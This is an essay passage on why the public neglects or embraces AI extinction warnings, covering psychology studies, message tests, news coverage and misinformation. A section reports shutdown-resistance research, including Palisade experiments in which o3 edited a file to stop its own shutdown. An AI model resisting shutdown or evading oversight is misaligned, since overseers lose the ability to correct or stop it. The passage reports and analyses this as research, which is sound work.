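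Exponential growth bias should make people expect advanced AI too late, but the American public wasn't obviously slow to expect it. In 2018, 39% of American adults thought there was at least a 60% chance that, within ten years, machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. AI researchers at the time mostly expected something similar decades later, though the public may have guessed early for bad reasons. People can also understand exponential growth and doubt that it will continue, like the researcher in Field's survey who objected to extending a line on a graph. The bias probably makes forecasts such as *AI 2027* harder to believe, but it doesn't explain well why people who already believe them fail to act.

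Psychological distance is the feeling that something is far away in time or space, happens to other people, or is hypothetical. In 1998, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked people to describe ordinary activities they imagined doing either tomorrow or next year. Participants described the distant activities more abstractly. For example, they described reading a science-fiction book next year as broadening their horizons, and reading it tomorrow as turning pages. If extinction feels distant, people may agree in the abstract that it could happen but not think of anything to do about it.

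In a survey of British people, Alexa Spence and colleagues (2012) found that those who felt closer to climate change were generally more concerned about it. But those who expected serious effects in poor countries were also more willing to act, so distant dangers can motivate people too. Because the study was a survey, it can't establish whether feeling closer to climate change made people more concerned, and concern could also have made it feel closer.

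Trippenbach and colleagues rely on a related finding called the self-reference effect. In the classic experiment, by Timothy Rogers and colleagues in 1977, people remembered adjectives better if they had considered whether the words described them. The experiment tested memory, so it doesn't show that people ignore dangers they can't relate to their own lives. Distance is still one of the more plausible explanations for the low priority of AI risk, because it can account for people who believe in a danger but do nothing about it. But testing it properly would mean giving people the same extinction warning with different dates or places, and comparing what they did.

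### Avoiding thoughts of death

Terror management theory holds that reminders of death cause anxiety, which people control by defending their self-esteem and their culture's beliefs. In its best-known experiment, published by Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues in 1989, 22 judges in Arizona set bail for a hypothetical woman charged with prostitution. Judges who had first answered questions about their own deaths set an average bail of $455, compared with $50 for the other judges.

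By 2010, hundreds of experiments had reported effects of this kind, and a review of 277 of them by Brian Burke and colleagues found a fairly strong average correlation of 0.35. But journals are more likely to publish positive results. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated a classic study in which Americans who had thought about death more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States to one who criticised it. They found no effect across 17 laboratories and 1,550 participants, even in versions designed with advice from the original researchers. Supporters of the theory replied that the team had departed from its plan for which laboratories to include, and reported some effect when they reanalysed the data. The failed replication makes the theory a poor basis for confident advice about AI, though it does not refute every finding in the field.

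Even if the classic results are right, they mostly concern how people treat those who challenge or uphold their values, as when a judge sets a harsh bail, rather than whether people avoid the subject of death. Research on frightening messages is more relevant. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 participants and found that such messages had a modest positive effect on people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour, averaging 0.29 standard deviations. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do, and the team found no circumstances in which they backfired. Most of this research was about risks such as illness, where individuals can do something about the danger, such as getting vaccinated. Warnings about superintelligence usually offer no comparable remedy, and this may weaken them more than the mention of death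 does.

### How bad people think extinction would be

People might also neglect extinction because they don't see it as very different from other terrible events. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a larger difference between peace and the war with survivors than between the two wars. He thought the opposite, because survivors could rebuild civilisation, but extinction would destroy humanity's future.

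Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, an unspecified catastrophe that killed 80% of people, and one that killed everyone. Most ranked them in that order, and only they were then asked which difference was worse, the one between no deaths and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. Those who chose the second considered extinction "uniquely bad".

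The researchers also tried four other versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the third, the researchers asked participants to remember the long-term consequences and pointed out that survivors could recover. In the last, they told participants that if humanity survived, it would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression.

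| Participants | Ordinary version | Zebras | Sterility | Long-term reminder | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 44% | 47% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 35% | 29% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | – | – | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | – | – | – | 95% |

The percentages are the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. All the increases for the public and the students were statistically significant, except the increase for sterility among Americans. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and neglect the lost future. This would explain the zebra result, because people feel less for individual zebras and can think about the species instead.

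The long-term reminder doubled the share of British participants who called extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that many had not considered the future. But the reminder strongly hinted at the answer the researchers had in mind, and half of those who read it still disagreed. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to call extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought might therefore lead people to this view, but other differences between the participants could also explain the result.

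People who work on existential risk responded very differently, though there were only 28 of them in the ordinary version. They may have been drawn to the cause because they already believed that extinction is uniquely bad. They may also have learned the argument afterwards, since the researchers recruited them through groups in which it is popular.

Someone can reject Parfit's view and still have good reason to prevent extinction. In a separate survey by the same team, 78% of 183 Americans said that human extinction would be bad, and on average they felt strongly that it needed preventing. If AI has even a 5% chance of killing everyone alive, the deaths alone would justify a great deal of effort. Neglect of the distant future therefore can't explain why people who expect AI to kill them and their children rank that risk below the cost of living, though it may explain why the public doesn't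 share the priorities of some philosophers.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics of the extinction claim say it distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

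Participants saw five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

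The table shows the effects of the extinction headlines on these ratings. The last column is the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the adjustment, about three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold even if all of them were false.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
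|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
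| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The change was small, a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but people saw only five headlines, and by 2024 many in the control group had presumably seen similar ones in the news.

Only one result looks like distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment, and in the larger third experiment it was slightly in the other direction. Hoes and Gilardi are right that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, but their title makes a stronger claim.

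The control group thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and that existential harm was less likely. But they gave the two about the same score for impact if they happened, even though one was a catastrophe for humanity and the other included biased decisions. This may be the same insensitivity to magnitude that Desvousges found with birds, or a ten-point scale may leave too little room above a serious social problem for something thousands of times worse.

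In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public debate about present and future risks shouldn't be "either-or". That seems fair for individuals, who can worry about both. But governments have limited time and money, and a minister who spends a day at a summit on superintelligence can't spend it on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the finding about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Critics who worry about those resources need evidence from budgets and legislation, which a survey experiment can't provide.

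### A contest between 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues asked which warnings would make people act. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They used best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages. With actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind, they picked the most and least compelling of the four.

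Suppose that one question offers these four messages, which are invented:

- AI could replace the jobs that young people start in.
- AI chatbots could harm your child.
- AI could help terrorists make a biological weapon.
- AI could cause human extinction.

A woman picks the first message, about jobs, as most compelling and the last, about extinction, as least compelling. These two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons. She finds the jobs message more compelling than the other three, and the messages about children and weapons more compelling than the one about extinction. Her choices don't show whether she prefers the message about children or the one about weapons.

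The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times they saw it. A message seen 3,500 times, and picked as most compelling 700 times and least compelling 1,050 times, would score −350/3,500, or −0.1. A score of zero means that people picked it as most and least compelling equally often. This method has an advantage over asking people to rate each message from 1 to 10, because they can't rate every message highly.

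Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also scored well. Messages about weapons did moderately well. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk were more likely to lose than win, and existential risk scored lowest. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18–24, although the abstract says it was the weakest theme in every group.

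These results are a good reason to doubt that extinction is the most attractive opening for a mass campaign, but a ranking can't show how well any message works. People could rank the 18 messages in the same order whether all of them doubled the number of people who contacted their representatives or none had any effect. The test had no comparison group that saw no messages, and participants only chose between sentences.

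People's guesses about what would move them may also be wrong. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. So jobs, the winning theme, could be rather bad at producing political action.

Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. The mental health theme would have averaged about zero without one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Different or better-written messages about extinction might likewise have scored differently. An average can also hide a small group of enthusiasts, so a message that most people dislike could still be the best one for recruiting a few hundred researchers.

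The results also count against some of the team's own explanations. If people couldn't bear reminders of death, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done as badly as those about extinction, but they did better. Focus group participants also kept returning to the suicides of two teenagers who had used chatbots, which suggests they weren't avoiding the subject. People also responded to dangers that didn't affect them personally. Those aged 65 and over were among the most responsive to messages about jobs, and people without children ranked the children theme second. These results fit a preference for concrete harms better than a fear of death or a concern with oneself.

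Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which also ran a five-country survey on AI. Their results support the strategy they recommend, which is to start with familiar harms and use the resulting pressure to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that this could stall at something superficial, such as parental controls on chatbots, and their message test provides no evidence on whether it would.

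A larger British experiment had a similar result for extinction. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026, measuring their willingness to act after reading about different AI harms. Human extinction was the least mobilising subject, scoring 14 out of 100. This makes it less likely that the American result came only from three badly written sentences. But willingness to act is self-reported, and people often don't do what they say they will.

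Neither result means campaigners have to leave extinction out. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reactions as they watch or listen to a message. The firm reported that both conservatives and liberals found one story in favour of safety rules compelling. It began with current problems such as jobs and data centres, moved on to the Hugging Face break-in and ended with future catastrophes. These were focus groups, so the result is only suggestive. To find out whether the order matters, someone would need to give one randomly chosen group the story in reverse order.

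### Direct warnings, messengers and lasting effects

The best recent evidence on how people respond to a direct warning comes from Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys taken before and after an evening about Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026, which included a talk, a conversation between two sides and questions from the audience. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who thought that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

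People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most, with 60% raising them and nobody lowering them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them. One would expect this pattern if the argument was new to only some of the participants. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that people instinctively reject talk of extinction.

The event is still much weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. People who attend an evening event about extinction are unusually interested in it, as their starting median of 50% shows. There was no comparison group, and some may have given higher numbers because they had just been with people who took the risk seriously. The question also asked what would happen if AI development continued unimpeded, so 70% is not a forecast of what will happen. Nearly everybody already called the risk a global priority, so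 the event couldn't show whether a blunt message leads ordinary voters to give it higher priority.

The studies measured different things, which may explain why warnings of extinction were less compelling than other messages in one but changed minds at Harvard in the other. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which of several short sentences was most compelling, while the Harvard audience heard a long argument and could ask questions. People may find a one-line claim about extinction absurd but a careful explanation of it convincing. Gates's long conversations with AI researchers suggest something similar.

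Experiments provide less evidence about who should deliver the warning. In a 2018 experiment, some Americans read a warning from Elon Musk that competition over AI could cause a third world war, some read one from Stephen Hawking that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, and some read neither. In each group, between 48% and 51% agreed that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China on AI. YouGov's 2023 experiment on support for a pause also found that quoting technology leaders had little effect. Famous names seem to add only a little, but neither experiment attributed the same words to different speakers, which would have isolated the speaker's effect.

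AI researchers disagree far more about extinction than climate scientists do about whether humans are causing climate change. Campaigners can truthfully say that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing it, but with AI they can honestly say only that many experts see a serious risk. Bojana Većkalov and colleagues (2024) tested the climate message on more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. It corrected their beliefs about what scientists think and slightly increased their worry, but it did not directly increase support for public action. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that for jobs and children, describing the risk worked better than appealing to consensus.

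Hardly anybody has measured whether the effects last. Hoes and Gilardi questioned people straight after they read the headlines, and the Harvard survey did not continue after the event. Gates's follow-up of AI researchers comes closest to a long-term measurement, but it had no comparison group. A change of a quarter of a point could easily disappear within a week, particularly if people then see other headlines. It could also grow if a later news story reminded them of the warning.

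Testing whether warnings change behaviour would take larger experiments than most of these. Suppose that 3% of people sign a petition without seeing a warning and 4% sign after seeing one. A campaign would welcome a third more signatures, but researchers would need about 5,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Comparing six themes with a control group would take about 37,000 people, and more if the researchers also compared the themes with each other.

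## How other commentary competes with careful claims

People in experiments read the text that researchers give them, but in ordinary life a careful argument about AI risk usually reaches people after journalists, campaigners and celebrities have shortened it. It also competes with films and worse arguments. For example, the claim that an AI system may resist being switched off can change a lot as people retell it.

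### One claim, from paper to headline

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system would tend to resist being switched off, because that would get in the way of almost any goal. He was describing a tendency that designers could counteract, and his argument doesn't require the system to feel fear or be conscious.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, later made the conditions more exact by analysing a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance that its action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true, she will allow only the helpful action, so waiting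 is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and is the robot's best option. But if the robot is certain that the action would help, it gains nothing by waiting, and if the person sometimes makes mistakes, it does better by acting without letting her decide. On this analysis, only some systems would resist being switched off.

In 2025 Palisade Research gave real models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs by editing a small file on the computer, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that conflicting instructions had confused the model, since it had also been told to finish the problems. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it complied every time. Palisade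 then tried clearer instructions on more models and found that some still interfered with the shutdown, in one case in up to 97% of runs.

*The Independent*'s headline in May 2025 was "AI revolt: New ChatGPT model refuses to shut down when instructed". The model had complied with that instruction in 93 out of 100 runs. A week later, an opinion article in the *Wall Street Journal* began with the claim that a model "rewrote its own code to avoid being shut down". The model had edited a file that controlled the computer it was working on, not its own code. The article gave both of Palisade's figures correctly further down, but many readers stop at the first sentence.

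Sceptics can exploit this kind of exaggeration. Someone who learns that the model never rewrote its own code may conclude the whole subject is nonsense, although the real experiment found something its designers didn't want and couldn't fully explain.

### Films, celebrities and extreme forecasts

*Terminator 2* (1991) contains a version of the same claim. Skynet, a military computer, becomes self-aware, and when its panicked operators try to shut it down, it starts a nuclear war. The film replaces Omohundro's reason for resisting shutdown with a conscious machine's desire to live. A viewer who thinks machines can't be conscious can then reject the claim without having heard Omohundro's argument for it.

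*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) quotes an expert's complaint about journalists who "insist on putting a picture of the Terminator on every single article". Baum, who works on catastrophic risks, thinks such pictures strengthen an existing bias. Most people see technology as a tool under human control and regard machines that turn on their makers as science fiction, so a picture from a film invites them to treat the argument about AI risk as science fiction too. This is plausible, but he doesn't cite an experiment comparing readers who saw the picture with readers who didn't.

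Headlines can have a similar effect without a picture, because words such as "refuses" and "revolt" suggest a mind. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examined 18,032 articles published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024. Language that attributed human-like thought to AI was present but not dominant. It varied more between outlets than between regions, so editors seem to have some choice about whether to use it.

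Baum also suggests that popular media circulate casual remarks by celebrities while careful scholarship gets little attention. In 2014, for example, Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". The remark is short and memorable, but it gives no reason to believe it. A journalist can quote it in full but would have to summarise a paper such as *The Off-Switch Game*.

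Extreme forecasts have another advantage, because journalists like to present two sides. A television producer who wants a lively debate will invite one researcher who expects a catastrophe and one who dismisses the idea. Viewers will then see a field divided between alarm and dismissal, and won't hear from the many researchers whose estimates fall in between. Baum recommends steering journalists towards questions that are really open, such as how far governments should regulate AI, since these also make good debates.

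### How much of the news is about extinction

Studies of news coverage can help test whether extinction talk is drowning out everything else, because they can measure how common it is. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find the articles that reported harmful effects of AI, 16,312 in all, and to summarise each effect. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

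| Type of risk | Share of articles reporting a harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and emotional harm | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an article could report several risks. The 7.2% for existential risk comes to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all the AI articles in the sample. Even this figure may overstate the prominence of existential risk, since an article that mentions extinction in one sentence counts as much as one devoted to it.

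GPT-4o also made mistakes. When Allaham and colleagues compared its labels with their own, they judged about 15% of GPT-4o's labels plainly wrong. They kept only categories in which it had found at least 70% of the real cases, but in some of these only about 65% of its labels were right. If existential risk was one of those categories, the missed cases and wrong labels would nearly cancel out, because 7.2% × 0.65 / 0.70 is about 6.7%. A larger problem is that the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mostly because of paywalls and dead links, and newspapers that charge readers may cover AI differently.

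A study's choice of categories can also make its figures easy to misread. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, analysed 12,385 articles from six countries using a different list of risks. The list had no separate entry for extinction, which fell under "AI system safety, failures and limitations" together with chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. About 20% of the American articles that reported a harm mentioned something in this category. Someone could misquote that figure as the share of coverage about AI catastrophe.

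Within that category, right-leaning American outlets focused on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones focused on AI that didn't work well enough. The 27-country study found a similar difference: existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. Yet by September 2026, American liberals were much more worried about extinction than conservatives. Either the coverage has changed since 2024, or people's worries don't simply follow the coverage in outlets on their own side.

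Other studies suggest that journalists are more sober than their critics think, at least in large newspapers. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyses 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. Their tone was mostly cautious, and they dealt more with AI's present uses than with speculation about its future. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that found reporting in leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023 was also more critical than people had assumed.

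British coverage in 2018 was less critical. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, nearly 60% of articles were about the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Careful warnings were probably competing mainly with industry promotion at that time.

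All these samples end by October 2024, so they miss the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings of 2026. They also cover news outlets but not social media, where the worst commentary may well appear.

### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues used Google search data to see whether coverage of extinction made people curious. Searches for "AI extinction" between August 2021 and September 2025 peaked in late May 2023, when hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence warning. The British government's AI safety summit that November had little effect on searches. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025, after news reports about a 16-year-old who had talked to a chatbot before killing himself. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time.

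These results fit the team's argument that concrete harms attract more interest than extinction does. But Google doesn't publish the number of searches, only a graph on which the highest point is set at 100 and everything else is scaled to it. If searches for "AI suicide" peaked at 20 times the level of "AI extinction", the line for "AI extinction" would never rise above 5 and would look flat, even if those searches had grown tenfold. Few people would type "AI extinction" in any case. Someone who had read the 2023 warning might search for "Geoffrey Hinton" or "is AI dangerous", or might not search at all because she already knew as much as she wanted to. Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative, because searches are volatile and don't predict whether anyone will stay involved.

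### Why false impressions last

A false impression can survive a correction that people understand and accept. In the experiments that Baum describes, people read a story and then a correction to it. In one example, they read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, then learned that there had been no chemicals. They accepted this, but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story. People keep the old version in memory and only gradually lose access to it. Someone who once read that an AI rewrote its own code may still believe something similar after reading a correction.

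Baum also warned that denying a false statement can strengthen belief in it, because people remember the statement and forget the denial. Later research has mostly failed to support this. Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker, whose earlier work he relied on, co-wrote *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, which advised people not to avoid correcting errors for fear of a backfire. Corrections help, but they often don't remove the error completely.

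Baum therefore puts more weight on prevention, though he admits that researchers know less about it. He suggests, among other things, briefing the people journalists call. He compares AI researchers who don't study superintelligence to television weather forecasters, whom the public often treats as climate experts although climate is a different subject. American climate scientists have run courses for forecasters, and similar courses might work for computer scientists.

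Another suggestion is to make false claims hurt the reputations of the people who make them. In one experiment, researchers warned randomly chosen state legislators by letter that bad ratings from fact-checkers could damage their careers, and those legislators were then less likely to be caught making false statements. Baum proposes spreading the message that "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI", but he recognises that attacking people can damage useful relationships and that professional contrarians may enjoy being attacked. The risk to relationships seems a serious drawback for the field of AI risk, which needs the goodwill of computer scientists who are already suspicious of it.

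People can also learn about an error before they encounter it, which psychologists call inoculation. Someone who already knows that "shutdown" experiments involve editing a file is less likely to believe the next story about a machine rewriting itself. Once an error has spread, Baum recommends explaining in detail what is wrong and why. This works well in classrooms but takes more time than a television interview allows.

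Baum's main example of a false statement came from Pinker, a sceptic. In 2018 Pinker wrote that as far as he knew there were no projects to build AGI, because it would be "commercially dubious" and the concept was "barely coherent". He was plainly wrong about the projects, since a survey the year before had found 45 of them, including DeepMind, OpenAI and one at Harvard, Pinker's own university. Baum also treats the remark about coherence as false because AGI has a journal and a professional society. That doesn't show the concept is coherent, since people can found a journal about a confused idea, and reasonable people still disagree about what AGI means.

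Baum's definition of misinformation is too broad for the same reason. It includes disputed claims that later prove false, so when two experts disagree about whether an AI could fool its safety testers, one of them must be spreading misinformation. The word would be better kept for false claims that people could already have checked, such as Pinker's claim about projects or the *Wall Street Journal*'s claim about code.

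### Whether extinction talk is itself the noise

Many critics think the claim that AI could cause human extinction drowns out better work. In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called it a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problems regulators needed to solve. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2026) lists this "Distraction Argument" as one of three common objections to worrying about existential risk.

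The headlines that Hoes and Gilardi showed people did not consistently distract them from present harms. There is mixed evidence on whether institutions shifted money and political attention away from those harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of extinction headlines, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose after the warnings of spring 2023. But three of the four discussions of risk at the British summit that November concerned catastrophic dangers or loss of control.

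This evidence suggests that talk of extinction didn't cause a large, immediate distraction from present harms. It doesn't rule out a smaller one, because interest in all AI topics was growing after ChatGPT, and present harms might have received even more attention without the talk of extinction. Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, has since said publicly that he was wrong. He thinks campaigners on present harms and on catastrophic risks have often benefited from each other's work, even though they rarely cooperate.

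A second charge is that warnings advertise AI products. A company that says its software might end the world also implies that the software is extremely powerful. *Nature* wrote in a 2023 editorial that talk of AI destroying humanity "plays into the tech companies' agenda". Some executives may well have seen this advantage. But Baum expected companies to play down the risks, because tobacco and fossil-fuel firms spent decades persuading people that their products were safer than they were. A company could do both, by stressing power to investors and safety to regulators. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles were more positive about an AI tool when they quoted only its developers or sellers. In 2021 and 2022, at least, companies mostly seem to have promoted AI by praising it.

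The third charge is about who produces the claims. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that effective altruists and people interested in existential risk have formed a self-sustaining community. The paper examines the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. According to the paper, the same network recruits newcomers, pays for research and decides which answers deserve prizes, and its members then carry its ideas into companies, universities and government. This is a fair warning that reports from the network may not be independent of one another. But every new field needs money and recruits, and many of the same observations would apply to early climate science or to the study of algorithmic bias.

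Better content analysis could help separate the three charges. Researchers could take a random sample of articles about extinction and record who employs and funds each person quoted. If the talk is mainly advertising, company executives should dominate, and the articles should cluster around product launches and fundraising. If a funded network is amplifying the talk, most of those quoted should depend on the same few donors. If the talk is a distraction, newspapers that run more extinction stories should later run fewer about bias or surveillance than similar newspapers. All three charges could be true to some degree.

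None of these results would show whether the claim is right. Tobacco companies paid for some accurate research, and people believe in astrology without having any financial interest in it.

Jascha Bareis and his team reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. According to Human-IST's *AI going rogue?* (2026), they found a fragmented literature with "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Some of the weak commentary has therefore passed peer review, so advocates can't blame all of it on journalists and film-makers.

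### What "fringe" should mean

People on both sides call their opponents fringe. When scientists mark some people or claims as outside proper science, sociologists call it "boundary work". Calling someone "fringe" is useful when it protects a field from cranks, but people can also use the label to dismiss an argument because of its conclusion. If "fringe" means "believes that AI could kill everyone", then Hinton is fringe however strong the evidence for his view.

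It makes more sense to call an argument "fringe" when people state it with far more confidence than it warrants. People making fringe arguments misreport their evidence, hide their assumptions or ignore well-known objections. By this standard, the gap between Geoffrey Irving's estimate of a 50% chance of extinction and Yann LeCun's of less than 1% doesn't make either one fringe. The claim that a model rewrote its own code is fringe, even though a leading newspaper published it, and so is Pinker's claim that nobody was trying to build AGI. An accurate description of Palisade's experiment is not fringe, even if the person giving it has no degree.

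Readers without training can't easily judge technical arguments, so they rely on credentials and on whether a conclusion sounds absurd. This is reasonable, since most conclusions that sound absurd are false and a surprising claim needs more evidence than a familiar one. But anyone can check whether an article describes its source correctly, and that check alone would catch many of the worst articles.

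Advocates often fear that the public will judge all of them by their strangest ally. A study of drug advertisements gives this fear some support. Niro Sivanathan and Hemant Kakkar (2017) found that people who read about serious and minor side effects together thought the drug less dangerous than people who read only about the serious ones, because the minor side effects diluted the impression made by the serious ones. A list of ten AI dangers that includes some silly ones might similarly frighten people less than a list of the strongest two.

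Strange allies can also make moderate ones look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments on animal rights and climate campaigns, with 2,772 participants. Support for a moderate group rose when people read about another group in the same movement that used extreme tactics, such as destroying property. Extreme demands alone did not have this effect. The strangest AI-risk advocates differ from the others more in what they predict and demand than in their tactics, so moderates can't count on gaining from the contrast.

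## What happened to cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

People who worry that early publicity or embarrassing allies can ruin the prospects of a serious subject usually cite cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. Cryonics is the practice of storing people at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making things with tiny machines that put molecules in place one at a time. Enthusiasts promoted both ideas to the public early, most scientists in the nearest established fields rejected them, and neither has attracted much research money.

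The comparison with AI risk draws heavily on Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, which Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, published in 2017. Open Philanthropy wanted lessons for its grants on AI risk. Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had sought a popular audience before doing much technical work. The coverage annoyed cryobiologists (who study the effects of cold on living things) and chemists, some of whom wrongly suspected that it was bringing in a lot of money. The advocates also spoke dismissively of these scientists, who responded by shutting them out. Each field thus lost the people best able to join it. But Muehlhauser is very uncertain whether any of this made much difference to the fields' growth.

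### How scientists shut people out

Muehlhauser calls the last stage "boundary work". In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) asked how scientists describe science in public when they want authority, jobs or money, or want to deny these to a rival. He found that they pick whichever features of science put the rival outside it. He set aside the old question of what really separates science from everything else.

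Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a physicist and popular lecturer in Victorian London. Tyndall called science practical and based on observation when he compared it with religion, but theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Gieryn doesn't think Tyndall was dishonest, since science has all these features and Tyndall chose the ones that suited his argument.

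Gieryn's account of phrenology, the study of character from bumps on the skull, is closer to these cases. In 1818 its leading advocate in Edinburgh, George Combe, told audiences to test it by their own observations. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged him to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on it. Combe replied that the experts were prejudiced, and compared himself to Galileo. Edinburgh University refused him its chair of logic, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science wouldn't let him form a phrenological section.

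The anatomists had selfish reasons to exclude Combe, who was claiming their subject and inviting the public to judge it, but they also had good arguments. Combe believed that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men. Hamilton measured it and found the opposite, and Combe answered that phrenology dealt only in estimates. Scientists can therefore act out of self-interest and still be right, so excluding someone is not evidence that he had a point.

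### Cryonics

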